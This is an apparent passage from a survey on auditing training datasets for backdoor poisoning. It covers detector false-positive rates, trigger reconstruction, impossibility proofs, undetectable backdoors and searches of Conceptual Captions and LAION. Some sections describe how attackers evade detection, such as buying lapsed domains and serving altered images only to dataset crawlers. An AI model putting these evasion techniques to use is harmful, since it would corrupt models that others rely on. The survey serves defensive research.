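Li and colleagues describe two other recent filters. BYE (2025) fine-tunes a model on the suspect data, then groups the examples by how the model divides its attention. MFBD (2026), like VDC, uses ready-made models to look for images that don't match their text. All of these methods rely on some assumption about how altered data differs from clean data.

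### Why most flagged images are clean

Almost all the images a detector flags can be clean, even if its test results are excellent. If 230 of the 2.3 million pairs from Conceptual Captions were altered, a detector that catches 95% of altered pairs at a false positive rate of 1% would flag about 218 altered pairs and 23,000 clean ones.

In general, if an attacker has altered a share p of the data, and the detector flags altered items with probability d and clean ones with probability f, the share of flagged items that are altered is

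pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

If 0.01% of pairs are poisoned, and a detector flags 95% of those and 1% of clean pairs, about one in 106 flagged pairs (0.94%) is poisoned. Checking every flagged pair for ten seconds would take 64 hours.

The same detector flags 23,000 pairs even if nobody has altered the dataset. The number of flagged pairs can't show whether an attack added another 218, because nobody knows the false positive rate precisely enough. A true rate of 1.01% instead of 1% would add 230 flags by itself.

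The best results on Conceptual Captions are better than this example. For the patch trigger with a ResNet-50, the false positive rate of 0.25% means the detector would flag about 5,700 clean pairs along with the 218 altered ones. For the clean-label attack, it would flag about 1,500 altered pairs and 258,000 clean ones. These figures also assume a cutoff that catches exactly 95% of the altered pairs, which Huang and colleagues could find only because they knew which pairs they had altered.

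Even so, a detector can save an auditor a lot of time. In the example with a 1% false positive rate, one in 10,000 pairs in the dataset is altered, compared with one in 106 flagged pairs. By the 3/p rule, an auditor who views about 320 randomly chosen flagged pairs has a 95% chance of finding an altered one, provided they can recognise it. This takes less than an hour, whereas randomly sampling the whole dataset would take 83 hours for the same chance.

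If the auditor sees nothing suspicious in those 320 images, the dataset probably doesn't contain an attack of this size that the detector catches 95% of the time. It could still contain attacks like the camouflaged ones on CIFAR-10, where the best of the four detectors found fewer than one altered image in seven. It could also contain triggers that the auditor can't see. For these, the auditor could check whether many of the flagged images come from the same website or have the same unusual caption.

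### Searching a trained model for triggers

Another approach is to look for the backdoor in a trained model. Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each class, it looks for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign almost any picture to that class. The program blends a pattern t into a picture x to get x′, as an attacker would, but with a separate strength s for each pixel. For a class c, it adjusts s and t to minimise

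L(x′, c) + λ‖s‖₁

averaged over a set of clean pictures. L is small when the model puts x′ in class c, and the second term keeps the pattern small.

For every class, some pattern can make a classifier assign any image to that class, even if the pattern has to be a large picture of the class itself. If most digits need a pattern of about 100 pixels, but nine pixels are enough to turn any digit into a "1", then the backdoor's target is probably "1". According to *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026), most detectors of this kind for classifiers calculate one number per class and look for a class whose number is far from the others.

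CLIP has no fixed list of classes, so an auditor has to choose the captions to test. Huang and colleagues adapted the method to CLIP and used it on a birthday-cake caption that recurs in Conceptual Captions. As a control, they ran it twice for "a photo of great white shark", a target they hadn't attacked. The patterns it produced worked 45% and 13% of the time. A search can thus find a moderately effective pattern even without a known backdoor, and the auditor needs controls like these to judge whether a result is unusual.

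### Triggers that nobody planted

Poisoned models also respond to patterns that the attacker never used. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) showed this in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, without the training data or the original trigger. They made the poisoned classifier less sensitive to tiny changes by combining it with a program that removes noise and averaging its answers over many noisy copies of each picture. They then altered pictures until the combined system misclassified them, and looked at what had changed.

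Obvious coloured patches were easy to see in the altered pictures when the classifier was poisoned, but seldom appeared when it was clean. The patches from poisoned classifiers usually had the colours of the planted trigger. The group cut out a patch, or made a plain square in the same colour, and added it to new pictures. These substitute triggers worked about as well as the original, and sometimes better. The same procedure didn't work on clean classifiers.

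The model probably responds to many pink patches because training never requires it to learn the exact trigger. If every altered picture contains a square with a lot of pink in it, a rule such as "a pink patch means airplane" fits the training data as well as a rule about that particular square. The method needs a person to pick out the patches and doesn't directly apply to other kinds of trigger, such as warping.

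A reconstructed trigger can work without resembling the planted one, which makes a poisoned model easier to recognise but the altered images harder to find. An auditor can identify the model without finding the real trigger, but a program that searches the dataset for copies of the reconstructed trigger may find none. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports a similar result in language models. The reconstructed triggers were mostly garbled text with little resemblance to the planted ones, yet their success rate was on average less than 5% below that of the planted triggers.

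### What the 2026 tests on language models found

The largest recent tests of trigger searches are on language models. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a workshop paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), found that some methods can flag a poisoned model but none reliably finds the backdoor. The searches tended to find jailbreaks instead, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training even if it has no backdoor.

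*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, July 2026) gives a fuller account, covering about 800 models with backdoors. On each model they searched, the researchers tried roughly 24,000 random words and word fragments and ranked them by how often each produced the unwanted behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases, but this was a generous test because the researchers had put the trigger on the list of candidates. Methods that build an input step by step using the model's gradients never recovered the trigger.

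Sometimes the trigger didn't stand out because many other inputs had the same effect. In one model meant to label requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random candidates changed the label. Hughes and colleagues point out that this is suspicious in itself, so an auditor might reject such a model without identifying the trigger.

The auditor in these tests knew which behaviour to look for. The group's blog post, *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, explains why this is necessary. A language model that answers in Spanish when the prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:" has something very like a harmless backdoor, and a search for any unusual response to any input would turn up countless similar examples.

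The figures don't carry over directly to images, where trying every candidate would be harder. A language model has a limited vocabulary, but a 3×3 grey patch with 256 levels per pixel has 256⁹ possible versions, about 5 × 10²¹, before counting different positions.

Test results can also depend on how researchers planted the backdoors. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025) found that detectors did much worse when models were trained on poisoned data more or less intensively than usual. Someone auditing a dataset can at least train the model themselves, which also lets them rule out tampering with the finished model as the cause of a backdoor. But even if they find no backdoor, the dataset could still produce one in a different type of model. The clean-label attack, for example, worked on the ResNet-50 but hardly at all on the ViT.

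### Tracing a known failure to training images

An investigator may start with a known failure, such as a model trained on CIFAR-10 that labels one particular photograph of an airplane as a frog. This kind of poisoning has no trigger to search for, but the investigator knows which picture the attacker was targeting and can look for the training images that contributed to the error.

Each training step on an image z changes the model's parameters by −η∇L(z), where L(z) is the model's error on z and η is the step size. The symbol ∇L(z) stands for the change in the parameters that would increase this error fastest. Now let L(x) be the error on the airplane photograph x, counting "frog" as the correct answer. The step changes it by approximately

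−η ∇L(x) · ∇L(z)

If this change is negative, the step made the model more likely to answer "frog". The investigator adds up these changes for each training image, using copies of the model saved at different points in training, and ranks the images by their total. A quicker method is to list the training images whose representations are closest to that of the photograph. In a feature-collision attack, the altered frogs should be near the top of this list, because the attacker designed them to have representations like the airplane's.

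Li and colleagues also cite a 2022 method called poison forensics, which traces attacks through the training data's effect on a model's parameters. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a more direct method for language models, a scanner that gets a poisoned model to repeat training examples it has memorised, including the poisoned ones. An image classifier outputs only labels, so an investigator can't get pictures out of it this way.

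A high rank is only a reason to suspect an image. To test whether a group of suspected images caused the failure, the investigator deletes them, trains a new model and tries the photograph again. They should also delete the same number of other images in a separate run, in case the failure disappears whenever some data is missing. Li and colleagues used similar controls for the BadCLIP++ attack. It worked about 4% of the time after they deleted the pairs TraceGuard had picked, but still more than 87% of the time after they deleted equally many pairs at random or by simpler scores.

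If the failure remains after the suspect images are deleted, they may still have been altered, because a few missed examples can keep an attack working. TraceGuard detected 91% of the altered pairs in ToxicTextCLIP, the attack that changes only captions. In a separate run, deleting only the pairs it had detected left the attack working 79% of the time, while deleting all the altered pairs reduced this to 1.55%. The investigator should therefore look for more images like the first suspects and repeat the test. This takes little processor time for CIFAR-10, but each round for CLIP on Conceptual Captions would take about another 100 hours.

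If deleting the images makes the failure disappear, those images caused it. They may still be honest labelling mistakes, so the investigator also has to check their source records.

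## Proofs about what detection can and cannot do

Every detector in those tests missed some attacks. Several groups have proved that no test on the data alone can catch every attack, but that a test can work if the auditor knows enough about the attack or about clean data.

### Planted triggers and natural features

Many detectors look for poisoned images as outliers, the way a statistician looks for a few false measurements among many good ones. The statistician's methods have guarantees because they assume something about the good measurements, such as that they roughly follow a bell curve. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) point out that nobody can describe ordinary photographs this precisely. They treat a trigger as just another feature, meaning any property of an image that a model can use to predict its label, like pointed ears for "cat". They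 argue that nobody can tell a planted feature from a natural one without further assumptions.

To illustrate this, the group generated pictures of hats, pasted them onto some of ImageNet's cats and kept the label "cat". Models trained on the result were more likely to predict "cat" when someone added a hat to a picture of something else. The pasted hats were only somewhat realistic, but an attacker with better editing software could make them look natural. Suppose two datasets contain exactly the same files, but an attacker added the hats in one and the cats' owners put real hats on them in the other. A program that reads only the files has to give the same answer for both, so it is wrong about one of them.

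Sometimes an attacker doesn't need to change the dataset. Adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can push models trained on the ordinary ImageNet towards the answer "tennis ball". Khaddaj and colleagues also cite earlier work in which deer antlers had a similar effect on CIFAR-10 models. A trigger that works although nobody planted it is called a natural backdoor. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) defines it as a fixed change that, when made to any input, causes a model trained normally on clean data to predict a different class, while people still see the original one. The paper argues that most kinds of planted backdoor have natural counterparts. Finding a working trigger in a trained model is therefore not enough to show that anyone tampered with the dataset.

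*EX-RAY* (2021) describes a method for separating the two kinds by comparing a trigger's effect on the model's features with the ordinary differences between the two classes involved. The method requires a few clean images of every class, and someone auditing a suspect dataset may have none they can trust.

### What existing detectors assume

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence has to assume something, whether or not its designers say so. They identify four common assumptions.

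| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean images have clearly different representations | An attacker can make them overlap, as Qi and colleagues did |
| The trigger has a certain form, such as a small patch | A hat can be large and still look ordinary |
| Poisoned images don't improve accuracy on clean images | Clean-label images may improve it |
| The features a model needs appear in more images than the attacker can alter | Some rare features matter for accuracy |

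The fourth assumption allows guarantees. Levine and Feizi divide the training images among many models and combine the models' predictions by vote. Each image is used to train only one model, so an altered image can change only one vote. If "frog" leads by 21 votes, ten altered images can't change the answer. This protects the user without finding the altered images. However, each model trains on only a small part of the data and misses rare features, so accuracy falls if the guarantee has to cover many altered images.

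### The trigger as the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. To define strength, they train models on many random parts of the dataset. Let g(k) be the average output on images with a certain feature when exactly k of the training images have it, leaving out models trained on the image in question. The output here is the margin, which is the model's score for the image's label minus its highest score for any other class. The strength of the feature is

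s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or how much one more example helps. A few pictures of a rare dog breed quickly improve a model's answers on that breed, whereas a few more pictures with sky in them hardly matter.

The group tried this on CIFAR-10 after adding a small red square to 1% of the training images and giving them all the same label. They trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the images, so the number of red squares varied from model to model. Models trained on more squares had larger margins on other images with the square, while their margins on clean images stayed the same.

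We can expect a trigger to be strong because it has no effect on a model trained without it but produces the attacker's chosen output in a model trained on all the poisoned images. The margin therefore has to rise steeply somewhere in between. If a natural feature in equally many images were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and there would be no basis for flagging the planted one instead.

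The auditor doesn't know which feature to measure, so the detector searches for a group of images that strongly support each other. It works as follows:

1. From the 100,000 models, estimate how much each training image raises or lowers the margin on every other one.
2. Start with a random group of images and swap images in and out as long as this increases their combined effect on each other, compared with the effect of the rest of the dataset.
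3. Repeat this 1,000 times for each of several group sizes, and give the highest scores to the images that most often end up in the final group.
4. Delete the top 10% and train a new model.

The swapping is a shortcut, because an exact search would take far too long. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that an exact search for a group of the right size would return all the poisoned images and no others, provided the trigger is sufficiently stronger than any other feature and the estimates are accurate enough.

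They tested the detector on eight attacks on CIFAR-10, with poisoning rates from 1.5% to 10%. Without a defence, the models correctly classified between 11% and 76% of images with the trigger. After the deletions, this rose to between 83% and 85%, while accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. An older method, which relies on the third assumption in the table, did slightly better on six of the attacks but reached only 71% on one of the clean-label attacks.

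The strongest-feature assumption failed in one of the eight settings. With 5% of the images poisoned, training on half the dataset already gave the model more examples of the trigger than it needed. Adding one more made little difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the images instead of 50% solved the problem. But the researchers noticed the failure only because they knew which images they had altered, and an auditor would have received a useless ranking with no warning.

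Every dataset has a strongest feature, so the detector gives an auditor a top 10% even when nobody has tampered with the data. The smallest attack in the tests used 750 images, far more than some attacks need. The method also takes too much compute for large datasets. If training one CLIP model on Conceptual Captions takes 100 GPU-hours, training 100,000 would take ten million.

### The theorem against universal detectors

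Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, turn the question into a formal test. Someone flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, they draw N training examples from a clean distribution P₀. If it lands tails, each example comes from a poisoned distribution P_b with probability γ and from P₀ otherwise. The detector has to guess how the coin landed, and its risk is

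R = ½ Pr(it flags a clean dataset) + ½ Pr(it passes a poisoned dataset)

Random guessing has a risk of ½. A universal detector with error α must have a risk of at most α for every allowed pair of distributions, even when the attack was designed to evade that detector.

The group excludes attacks that barely differ from clean data by requiring the total variation distance between P₀ and P_b to be at least 1 − β. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. With β = 0.001, someone who knew the attack could recognise at least 99.9% of the poisoned examples while wrongly flagging at most 0.1% of the clean ones.

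Even so, if the number of possible examples is infinite, no detector can guarantee a risk below ½. This is true even if the detector knows P₀ exactly. If the number of possible examples is a finite |X|, the detector needs a dataset of at least about

N ≈ √(β |X| ln(1/2α))

examples. Pichler and colleagues calculated this for α = 0.1 and β = 0.001. A 28×28 image with 256 grey levels has 256⁷⁸⁴ possible versions, so for MNIST the detector would need at least 10⁹⁴² images. For CIFAR-10 it would need 10³⁶⁹⁷. The bound is within reach only for very small datasets such as Iris, a table of flower measurements, where it is of the order of ten.

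The square root comes from the birthday problem. Suppose all possible images are equally likely in clean data, and the attacker secretly picks a random shortlist of M images and draws every poisoned example from it. No image on the shortlist looks unusual, so the only clue is repeated images. Repeats become likely only when the number of draws approaches √M, and the attacker can make M almost as large as β|X|.

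This proof doesn't settle what is possible for real photographs because it assumes that all possible images are equally likely, which would make almost every image random noise. The figure of 10³⁶⁹⁷ is therefore not an estimate of what an auditor of the real CIFAR-10 would need. The formal test also doesn't require the attack to work, and poisoned examples drawn from a shortlist of noise images might not create a working backdoor. For photographs, the cats-in-hats example is a better reason to doubt that a universal detector exists.

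The researchers give a small example of an attack that works and still gets past a particular detector. The data are 150 points in two groups, and the detector checks whether their positions along one fixed direction fit the clean distribution. The attacker, who knows this direction, gives about half the points the opposite label and moves them so that the detector's measurements keep the same distribution. The classifier's boundary shifts, but the detector doesn't raise an alarm. Checking a different direction might have exposed the attack, but the attacker could have planned for that one too.

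### When detection is possible

Pichler and colleagues also prove that a universal detector exists when there are few possible examples. It counts how often each one occurs and compares the counts with the known clean distribution. Its error is at most α if

α > 2|X| exp(−2Nγ²(1 − β)² / |X|²)

A black-and-white image of 2×2 pixels has only 16 possible versions. With α = 0.1, β = 0.001 and a poisoning rate of 10%, the formula guarantees detection with about 74,000 of these images. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the number rises to 7.4 million. These numbers are sufficient, but a better test might need fewer images.

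Detection is much easier when the auditor knows which attack to look for. The best possible test calculates how probable the dataset would be with and without that attack, and picks the more likely explanation. If clean digits never have a white square in the corner, the auditor only has to search for the square. The test then fails only if a poisoned dataset happens to contain no square, which is practically impossible with 60,000 images at a poisoning rate of 1%. An attack that adds hats to cats is harder to detect because clean photographs contain hats too, so the auditor would need to know how many cats with hats to expect.

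In a middle case, the auditor does not know the attack but can narrow down the possible clean and poisoned distributions. Pichler and colleagues prove that if the range is narrow enough for a program to learn from clean examples what counts as unusual, a detector with enough clean examples does almost as well as one that knows the attack.

### Detecting poison by training against it

Manoj and Blum use knowledge of the possible triggers differently. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), they prove that a backdoor is possible exactly when a model has room to learn one on top of its normal task. The model must be able to give the right answers on ordinary images and the attacker's answers on marked images, which ordinary data doesn't contain. In their proof, the number of poisoned examples that guarantees a successful attack doesn't depend on the number of clean examples. At least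 in this simplified setting, that is a reason to report the number of altered images as well as their share of the dataset.

One way to detect an attack is adversarial training, in which the model has to classify each image correctly both as it is and after the worst change from a given list. Suppose the list includes adding a white square to the corner. The model must then classify every clean seven as "7" even with the square added, but the poisoned sevens already have the square and are labelled "1". A model that can't memorise individual images can't meet both requirements, so its training error stays high.

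According to the theorem, with enough data, either the training error stays high and the user rejects the dataset, or the error becomes low and the model resists every trigger on the list. In a trial on MNIST, the training error rose with the share of poisoned images, and models with a low training error also resisted the triggers on new images.

Manoj and Blum also prove that finding enough of the poisoned images and training a resistant model are nearly the same problem. Someone who can filter out enough poisoned images can train a resistant model on the rest. Conversely, a resistant model still classifies a seven bearing the attacker's mark as a seven, which exposes the false label "1". The first proof allows up to a third of the data to be poisoned, and the second allows up to a sixth.

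All of this requires a list that includes the attacker's trigger. The theory also assumes that the clean labels are right and the poisoned ones wrong, so it doesn't cover clean-label attacks. In a real dataset, accidental labelling mistakes could also keep the error high. Manoj and Blum leave open how well the method detects attacks on deep networks, which can memorise many individual images.

### Undetectable backdoors and dishonest trainers

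Some backdoors are provably undetectable, but the proofs concern a dishonest trainer, who has far more control than someone who poisons a dataset. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for loan decisions. The company can add a hidden check for a digital signature to the model. Only the company can produce a valid signature, and an application that carries one gets whatever decision the company wants. Without the company's secret key, the bank has no practical way to find any input on which the model differs from an honestly trained one.

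In the paper's other main construction, the company runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the program's random numbers. An auditor who searched the bank's dataset would therefore find no tampering. For certain networks with one hidden layer, no efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one, even with access to all its weights and the training data. The proof assumes that certain problems used in modern cryptography are hard to solve.

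In a newer result for deeper networks, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*) plant a backdoor in a network's fixed random first layer. Even unlimited computing power would hardly help to tell the resulting model from an honestly trained one. The training data again stays the same.

Goldwasser and colleagues doubt that poisoned data alone could achieve this. They cite detectors such as spectral signatures as evidence that these strategies "likely fail to be undetectable". *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) likewise notes that a poisoner influences the model only indirectly, through the data, and can leave traces in the model's representations. This judgement rests on experiments, not a proof. Qi and colleagues' camouflaged attacks got past spectral signatures and three other detectors, but that is a much weaker result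 than getting past every efficient test.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if the secret rule for what counts as a trigger reaches the model only through the labels of the poisoned data, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker can learn the rule too. This is because training the model already amounts to learning the rule from examples, and the defender can repeat that training. In tests on four language models, the attacker's models learned a rule about one secret position in a list of 16 numbers with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models learned it with 85–93%. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, neither did better than chance.

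This proof doesn't solve the auditor's problem, because the defender starts with examples that someone has already identified as triggers. It also excludes poisoned inputs that an attacker has optimised using a secret key. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) also give the defender an input to start from, and the defender has to decide whether it is the trigger. They prove that this is possible for sufficiently simple classes of models if the attacker has to work with a randomly chosen trigger.

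### What an auditor can still test

An auditor can still test for attacks specified in advance, as long as the report names them. "No training image has a white square in these nine pixels" is a definite finding, but it doesn't rule out other triggers, such as hats. For a statistical detector, the report should also give the assumptions and the false positive rate on comparable clean data. Pichler and colleagues observe that almost all published tests of defences use only models with backdoors and don't report how often the defences flag clean models.

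The auditor can also use evidence from outside the dataset, such as an earlier copy. The auditor can compare the two versions of each picture without knowing what the trigger looks like or how photographs are distributed. The theorem does not rule this out, because the extra clean examples it allows the detector, however many there are, are new images of the same kind rather than earlier versions of the images in the dataset.

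Copies made before the attack would therefore show which of the two identical datasets had been tampered with. The cats in the earlier copy of the attacked dataset would have no hats, while those in the other would already be wearing them. The photographers' originals could serve the same purpose. Neither comparison would help with the tennis ball, because in that case nobody changed the data.

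## Searches of real datasets for signs of an attack

Researchers have mostly tested detectors on data they poisoned themselves, and very few have looked for poisoning by somebody else in the datasets people use. One group compared old and new copies of two link-based datasets, and another ranked the images in Conceptual Captions by how unusual they were. Neither group found anything that looked like a deliberate attack, but both left large parts of the data unchecked.

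### Domains that changed owner

Carlini and colleagues looked for traces of split-view poisoning, in which someone buys a lapsed domain and replaces the images on it. They thought it quite possible that this had already happened, since the attack was easy and had been available for years. They searched for domains where both the images and the owner had changed since the dataset's release. To check for a change of owner, they looked up the date of each domain's last purchase in its whois record, a public registration entry.

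Checking whether a domain has a new owner matters because changed images are common. In LAION-400M, about three quarters of the 5.6 million domains hosted at least one changed image.

The group began with Conceptual Captions because they had its original images, and they checked every domain that hosted more than ten of them. When they compared images by their CLIP representations, one domain met both conditions. It belonged to a squatter, someone who registers lapsed names to profit from the remaining visitors, and it answered every image request with an advertisement. When they compared cryptographic hashes instead, which also reveal small changes, they found two more domains. Both were false alarms, because the registrations had lapsed for a time but the same owners still ran the sites and had only re-encoded the images.

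The squatter presumably wanted advertising income, but the effect on the dataset is much like that of an attack. Anyone who downloads the images from that domain gets the same advertisement paired with many different captions. In their CLIP experiment, Carlini and colleagues also replaced many images with a single picture, but they chose 1,000 images whose captions all contained the same class name. The advertisement's captions probably have little in common, so a model is unlikely to learn to associate it with any particular thing.

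For domains with more than ten images, this search is fairly strong evidence against an ongoing attack, because the hash comparison should have exposed an attacker who had bought one and was still serving altered pictures. But the group didn't check smaller domains. Carlini and Terzis planted a backdoor with 300 altered image-caption pairs, and an attacker could supply that many from 30 domains with ten images each. At roughly $10 per domain, these would cost about $300 a year, though the attacker would still have to find domains with suitable captions.

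### The sample from LAION-400M

LAION-400M was harder to search because only the CLIP representations of its original images survive. Carlini and colleagues counted 175 million modified images across 4.1 million domains in April 2022, and 183 million across 4.2 million domains in August.

They then examined a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most modified images. Many still had their original owners, while others were for sale or had redacted records. The group reported no domain that appeared malicious or fitted the pattern of an attack.

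A sample this small could easily miss an attacker with a few dozen domains. Suppose the attacker owned 50 of the 4.2 million, none of them among the 700, and the sample contained 3,000 others chosen at random. The chance that it included at least one of the attacker's domains is

1 − (1 − 3,000/4,200,000)⁵⁰ ≈ 3.5%

Fifty domains could hold enough modified images for an attack. At an average of 44 per domain, they would hold about 2,200, more than twice as many as the researchers used for each target in their experiment.

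A search that finds nothing multiplies the odds of an attack by 1 − q, where q is the chance that the search would have revealed an attack if there was one. If an auditor starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that someone attacked LAION-400M through 50 domains like these, a clean result from a search with a q of 3.5% lowers that chance only to 9.7%. With a q of 95%, it would fall to 0.6%.

### Attacks that the domain search would miss

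Neither search could detect an attack that didn't involve buying a domain. If someone hacked a website and swapped its pictures, the owner and the purchase date would stay the same. If the altered picture was already online when the maintainers collected it, the image would not have changed since the dataset's release. In LAION-400M, comparing representations could also miss a small trigger.

An attacker could also serve poisoned images for a few weeks and then let the domain lapse again. Anyone who downloaded the dataset during those weeks would have them, but a later search would find only dead links.

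A server can also send different pictures to different visitors. The download program img2dataset identifies itself to every website as an old version of the Firefox browser. An attacker could send the altered picture only to visitors with that identifier, and a harmless one to an investigator who opens the address in an up-to-date browser. An investigator should request each suspicious image with both identifiers and compare the results.

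### The birthday cakes in Conceptual Captions

Huang and colleagues examined the pictures and captions themselves. They trained a CLIP model on the 2.3 million Conceptual Captions pairs they could still download, without planting any attack. They then ranked the images by outlier score, which measures how isolated an image's representation is, and inspected the top of the list by hand.

Besides placeholders for missing images, the researchers found 798 near-identical pictures of a birthday cake, all with the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". These made up roughly 0.03% of the image-caption pairs, more than three times as many as the researchers needed to plant a patch trigger in the same dataset.

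The cakes counted as outliers despite their number because a batch of 2,048 pairs contains only 0.7 of them on average.

Huang and colleagues suspected that the cakes worked as a trigger, so they used a trigger-recovery method, which searches for a pattern that pushes a model towards a chosen answer. They tried it on their own model and on a public one from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP. Adding the recovered patterns to ImageNet test pictures produced the cake caption 92.38% of the time on their own model and 98.92% on the public one. They concluded that Conceptual Captions contains an unintentional backdoor that is already present in a popular model.

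The evidence for a backdoor is weaker than it looks from these numbers. The recovery program started with one of the cake pictures, laid over the whole test image, and adjusted it. The control patterns for a great white shark started from random colours, and they worked only 45% and 13% of the time. A large enough picture of a cake should make any good CLIP model answer "birthday cake", whether or not its training data contained 798 copies. A fairer control would start from a photograph of a shark.

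Another reason for doubt is that OpenCLIP trained the public model on a different dataset, Conceptual 12M. Huang and colleagues don't report how often the cakes appear in that dataset. If the cakes are rare there, the repeated pictures can't explain why the pattern worked even better on the public model.

The most direct test would be to delete the 798 pairs, train a new model and run the recovery program again from the same starting picture. If the pattern then worked much less often, the repeated cakes would be the cause. This would take about 100 GPU-hours, and the group doesn't report trying it.

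### Telling an accident from a plant

Even if the cakes act as a trigger, nothing suggests that anyone planted them. Huang and colleagues call the backdoor unintentional, and the caption fits the pictures. The pictures probably come from a set of stock images with a different number on each cake. The software used to build Conceptual Captions removed details such as numbers, so captions that originally mentioned different numbers could have ended up identical.

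The dataset's public list gives the address of every picture, so an auditor could investigate further without training a model. The table shows what to look for.

| Evidence | More likely an accident | More likely a plant |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One stock-image site with many similar sets | Unrelated sites that one person registered or bought |
| Date | Archived copies from years before the dataset | All the pictures appeared shortly before collection |
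| Captions | They describe the pictures | Pictures of other things have the same caption |
| Effect | A cake makes the model answer "cake" | A small mark produces an answer useful to somebody |

The cakes look like an accident by the last two tests. Huang and colleagues don't report the sources or dates. None of these signs is conclusive, because a patient attacker could open a stock-image account and upload accurately captioned pictures years in advance. But it is hard to see what such an attacker would gain from the cakes.

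The group also inspected only part of the dataset by hand. They don't say how many images they viewed, and they never saw the million or so pairs whose links were dead. They would probably have noticed many copies of one picture more easily than a faint trigger in 300 different pictures.

### Everyday objects that could serve as triggers

Photographs often contain objects that the label doesn't mention, and an attacker can use one of these as a trigger by changing only the labels. In *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) mapped such objects in ImageNet and Open Images, a collection of about 1.7 million pictures with every object labeled. They wanted ready-made photographs for research on physical triggers, not evidence of tampering, because staging about 3,000 photographs for an earlier study had taken months.

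They began by drawing a graph in which each point is a kind of object and each line shows how many pictures contain both objects. An object makes a good trigger if it appears often and alongside many others, so they ranked the points by standard measures of how central each is. For each candidate trigger, they chose a group of classes that seldom appear together, so that the model wouldn't confuse them with the trigger. They kept only candidates with at least five such classes, each with 200 or more pictures without the trigger and 50 or more with it. They also excluded people and body parts, which turn up in too many photographs by chance.

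Many candidates remained. In ImageNet, jeans appear with mopeds and Siberian huskies, chain-link fences with tigers and toucans, and doormats with beagles and golden retrievers. In Open Images, the candidates included wheels, jeans and chairs.

To test the candidates, the group gave every picture containing the trigger object the same false label and trained models on the result. These pictures made up 20% of the training data. For Open Images, the attacks succeeded 68% of the time, and the models classified 72% of ordinary pictures correctly. Without the false labels, accuracy was 79% and the trigger never made the models predict the attacker's label. The objects could therefore serve as triggers, but appearing together in photographs didn't create this backdoor by itself.

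An auditor could use the same map to look for an attack. If someone had relabelled ImageNet's dogs on doormats, the pictures would match the originals exactly, but many of those dogs would have the same wrong label. Checking one candidate trigger in ten classes, with 50 pictures in each, would mean viewing 500 pictures, which takes about an hour and a half at ten seconds each. Checking the 50 highest-ranked candidates would take about 70 hours. Wenger and colleagues had to use other software to list the objects in ImageNet's pictures, since the official labels name only one object per picture. An auditor could compare the two sets of labels and view only the pictures where they conflict. The group doesn't report doing this for either dataset.

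Ordinary detectors might well miss such an attack. Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs triggers, identified the correct target in only 16% of the group's poisoned models. Spectral signatures flagged about 65% of the poisoned pictures, but deleting the flagged pictures and retraining reduced the attack's success by only 4% on average.

### Triggers in models trained on public datasets

Another way to search a dataset indirectly is to examine models that others have trained on it. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* describes a search of 56 downloaded models, including 20 trained on ImageNet and 20 on CIFAR-10. The researchers found 315 working triggers, with at least one in every model. One was a patch of about 22×22 pixels that made an ImageNet model give the same wrong answer for 93.82% of the 50,000 validation pictures.

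They call all of these triggers natural and attribute them mainly to the mix of images in the datasets. But they assumed the training data was clean and didn't check it. If someone had planted a trigger in ImageNet before its release, this search could have found it and counted it as natural.

To look for a planted trigger among the 315 patterns, an auditor could first test each one on other models trained on the same dataset. A pattern that works on only one model may be a quirk of that model. If it works on many, the cause is more likely to be in the data, and the auditor can search the training images for the pattern. Natural features can also affect many models, so the auditor would still need evidence such as an unexplained mark that always appears with the same wrong label.

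IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran into the same difficulty in its TrojAI programme, which it started in 2019 to find backdoors in finished models. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that natural triggers make it hard to tell a flawed model from one that somebody attacked. Their example is a model that always associates cows with grass. The programme did not cover searching training data for poisoned examples, so its tests provide no direct evidence about the public image datasets.

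*CLIBE* (2024) reports a scan of 49 popular text models from Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets. The scan flagged three as suspicious, and one of them misclassified 96% of test sentences containing a suspected trigger. The researchers told Hugging Face, which suggested discussing the model on its forum. Tampering with that model is still only suspected, and the result doesn't show whether a public dataset was the source.

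### Nightshade and other protest tools

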